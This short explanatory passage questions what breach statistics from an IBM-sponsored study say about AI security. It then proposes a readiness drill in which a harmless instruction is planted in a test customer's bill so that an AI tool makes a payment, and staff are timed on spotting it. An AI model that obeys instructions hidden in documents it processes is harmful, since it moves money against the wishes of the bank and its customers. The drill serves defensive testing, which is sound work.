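A 2025 study sponsored by IBM covered 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* reports that 13% of them had experienced breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Because of how the sample was chosen, the 13% does not apply to organisations in general. The 97% concerns prevention more than response, and a company with poor access controls might still contain an attack quickly.

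A drill would measure readiness more directly. The bank could plant a harmless instruction in a test customer's bill and time how long staff take to notice the resulting payment, withdraw the tool and trace the payment to the bill. Researchers could run the same drill at a random sample of companies to see whether those with a written AI response plan respond faster than those without one.
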